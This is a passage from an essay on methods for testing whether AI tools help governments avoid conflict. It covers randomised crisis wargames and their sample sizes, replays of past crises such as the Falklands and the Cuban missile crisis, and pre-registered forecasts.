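Published research on AI is even less help with the other inputs. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, searched for studies that test AI systems on the work of foreign policy. Of the 79,954 records they screened, most of them papers published since 2018, 12 were relevant. Seven of these used strategy games such as Diplomacy and Civilization as stand-ins. Only five dealt with real statecraft, including Rivera and colleagues' work on escalation by language models and Lamparth and colleagues' comparison of models with human experts. Both of these examine how models behave and do not test whether a government would do better with a model than without one.

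The count is probably too low. Pozniak and Sania used search terms to pick out 1,370 candidates from titles and abstracts, then had AI systems sort them and checked the important cases by hand. They also examined 500 of the records the search had excluded and found no missed papers. But that check cannot rule out a miss rate of 0.6 per cent, which would mean more than 400 missed papers. Their list of five also leaves out the Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark, which they cite elsewhere, and governments may have secret tests. Even 400 more papers would be only about half a per cent of the total, so the conclusion that researchers have neglected the subject seems safe.

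Pozniak and Sania propose testing AI tools on small, well-defined tasks, such as spotting signs of escalation or tracking whether a state is keeping an agreement. Researchers would compare people working alone, the tool working alone, and the two together. These comparisons would show whether the tool is accurate and whether officials rely on it too much. To learn whether accurate tools lead to fewer wars, researchers would also need tests in which the outcome of a dispute can change.

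### Crisis games with and without the tool

A randomised game can estimate how much a tool would reduce conflict if governments used it. Researchers write one crisis scenario, randomly choose which games include the tool, and compare the results. In the power-grid example, they could also randomise whether the break-in was an accident or an attack, then count the mistaken reprisals and the real attacks that went unanswered.

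Similar experiments already exist for other questions. In early 2023, researchers ran a randomised trial that varied what players with at least ten years' experience in national security knew about a rival's use of AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that the rival's level of AI had no observable effect on their strategy. War on the Rocks describes another set of games, in which deploying drones led to less escalation than deploying crewed aircraft.

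In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) used 580 players in 115 teams to study how cyber weapons affect nuclear crises. According to the archive record of Schneider's *International Crisis Stability War Game*, each game had one side and two moves, and no umpire decided the results of the moves. That design can show how a team reacts to a weakness in its own systems, but it cannot test a hotline or a mediator, because that requires another team that may refuse to answer.

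The main obstacle is the number of games needed. Suppose 30 per cent of games end in serious escalation without the tool. Researchers would need about 3,500 games in each group to have a good chance of detecting a tool that cuts this by a tenth, to 27 per cent. They would need about 540 in each group to detect a cut of a quarter, to 22.5 per cent. A trial the size of Schneider and colleagues' series, split into two groups, could reliably detect only a fall from 30 per cent to about 10 per cent or lower.

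A funder choosing between mediation software and hotlines needs a less precise answer, though. With the invented inputs above, the software does better than the hotlines only if it removes at least half of the risk from failed settlements. A trial with about 120 games in each group could detect an effect that large. If the trial found no such effect, the funder could keep its money in hotlines without knowing whether the software's true effect was 5 or 15 per cent.

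AI players could play thousands of games at low cost, but their behaviour depends heavily on the set-up. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The states avoided war, which surprised League and Dawson. They then raised the stakes and gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. Changing the scenario is a sensible way to explore, but researchers testing a tool should fix the scenario before the first game. Kenneth Payne argues in *AI Arms and Influence* that models could become a powerful way to study crises once researchers know where they reason like people and where they don't. For now, AI players are probably best used to find promising designs, which human players can then test.

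Human players are imperfect substitutes for leaders too. In lecture slides for ISODARCO (2024), a school on disarmament, Andrew Reddie lists the difference between elite and ordinary players and the effects of the laboratory among the open questions. Results can also depend on the method. Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, used an online game called SIGNAL to study whether low-yield nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely. The effect was significant in a survey, where people responded to fixed situations, but the game showed only a slight trend that could be chance.

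No game can reproduce the fear of losing a real city. Games also give little evidence about whether governments would adopt a tool, because the organisers hand it to the players, whereas governments have to buy it, trust it and persuade a rival to accept it. Most games end within a day, so they don't capture the problem of a state that expects to be much weaker in five years.

### Replaying past negotiations

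Researchers could also give a tool the information that mediators had in a past crisis and see what it would have advised. For example, they could give it the record up to the invasion of the Falklands in 1982 and ask whether Britain would fight. One correct answer would prove little, but researchers could repeat the test on dozens of crises whose archives are now open, chosen at random to avoid testing only famous ones.

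A modern language model's training data includes accounts of how these crises ended, so the model might recall the outcome instead of predicting it. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes how to avoid this with models whose training stops at a chosen date. It suggests training a model on one person's writings up to that date and testing it on what the person wrote later. The same method could work for an institution. Researchers could train a model on one foreign ministry's papers up to March 1982, have it predict the positions in the ministry's later papers, and score the predictions.

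A simulation of events that never happened can't be scored against the historical record, as *Time Machine Experiments* says of its own method. In *From Script to Stage* (2025), for example, AI agents replayed the 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis. In one version, the researchers forced the agent playing Kennedy to take a hard line throughout. Small clashes broke out on 23 and 24 October, and the simulation ended in a limited war. Two automatic measures of how closely the agents' decisions matched history gave scores of about 51 and 66, but neither can show whether a harder line from Kennedy would really have led to a limited war, a nuclear war or an earlier Soviet retreat.

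A replay can test whether a tool interprets a dispute correctly, but not whether good advice would have changed the result. Galtieri, for example, received a correct warning from Haig's envoy and ignored it. The archives also contain more about what governments wrote down than about what they hid, and a replay cannot test a program that both sides must trust.

### Forecasts registered in advance

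The effect on real governments is the hardest to measure, because it happens only once. Forecasters can help by publishing, before a tool comes into use, what they expect to happen with it and without it. They also have to define success in advance, so that nobody can redefine it later. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* gives examples of such questions. The institute and the forecasting site Metaculus asked professional forecasters about tension between the United States and China over roughly five years. One question was whether either country would build a neural network into its nuclear command systems before 2028, according to information public by 2038. The ten-year delay gives secret information time to become public, but funders need an answer sooner.

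Forecasts of rare disasters are nearly impossible to check. If 2045 arrives without a nuclear catastrophe, that will be almost no evidence for the superforecasters' forecast of 1 per cent over the experts' 5 per cent, because the two forecasts imply probabilities of 0.99 and 0.95 for that outcome. In a 2005 survey cited by Williams and colleagues, 79 security experts gave a median forecast of 20 per cent for a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack happened, but that would be the result four times out of five even if 20 per cent was the right probability.

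Forecasters should therefore predict events that can lead to war but happen more often than war does. For the AI incident channel, they could predict how many warnings it will carry, how long each government will take to answer, and how often a government will first learn of an incident from the victim. The two governments could also make a test call every month. A line that worked only half the time would have less than one chance in a thousand of connecting at least 20 of 24 calls, so two years of tests would reveal a real improvement. The tests would not show whether Beijing would answer after a collision at sea, since it has tended to refuse calls when relations are bad.

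Forecasts can't separate the effect of a tool from the effect of the conditions that led governments to adopt it, and the survey of nuclear experts has the same weakness. Choosing at random where to use the tool would solve this. A funder willing to pay for incident lines between neighbouring states could list 40 border disputes where both sides would accept one, set up lines in 20 chosen at random, and count the clashes in all 40. Clashes between small neighbours are common enough to count within a few years. The results would reflect both whether real governments use the lines and whether using them reduces clashes, but two great powers racing to build AI might behave differently from two small states in a border dispute.
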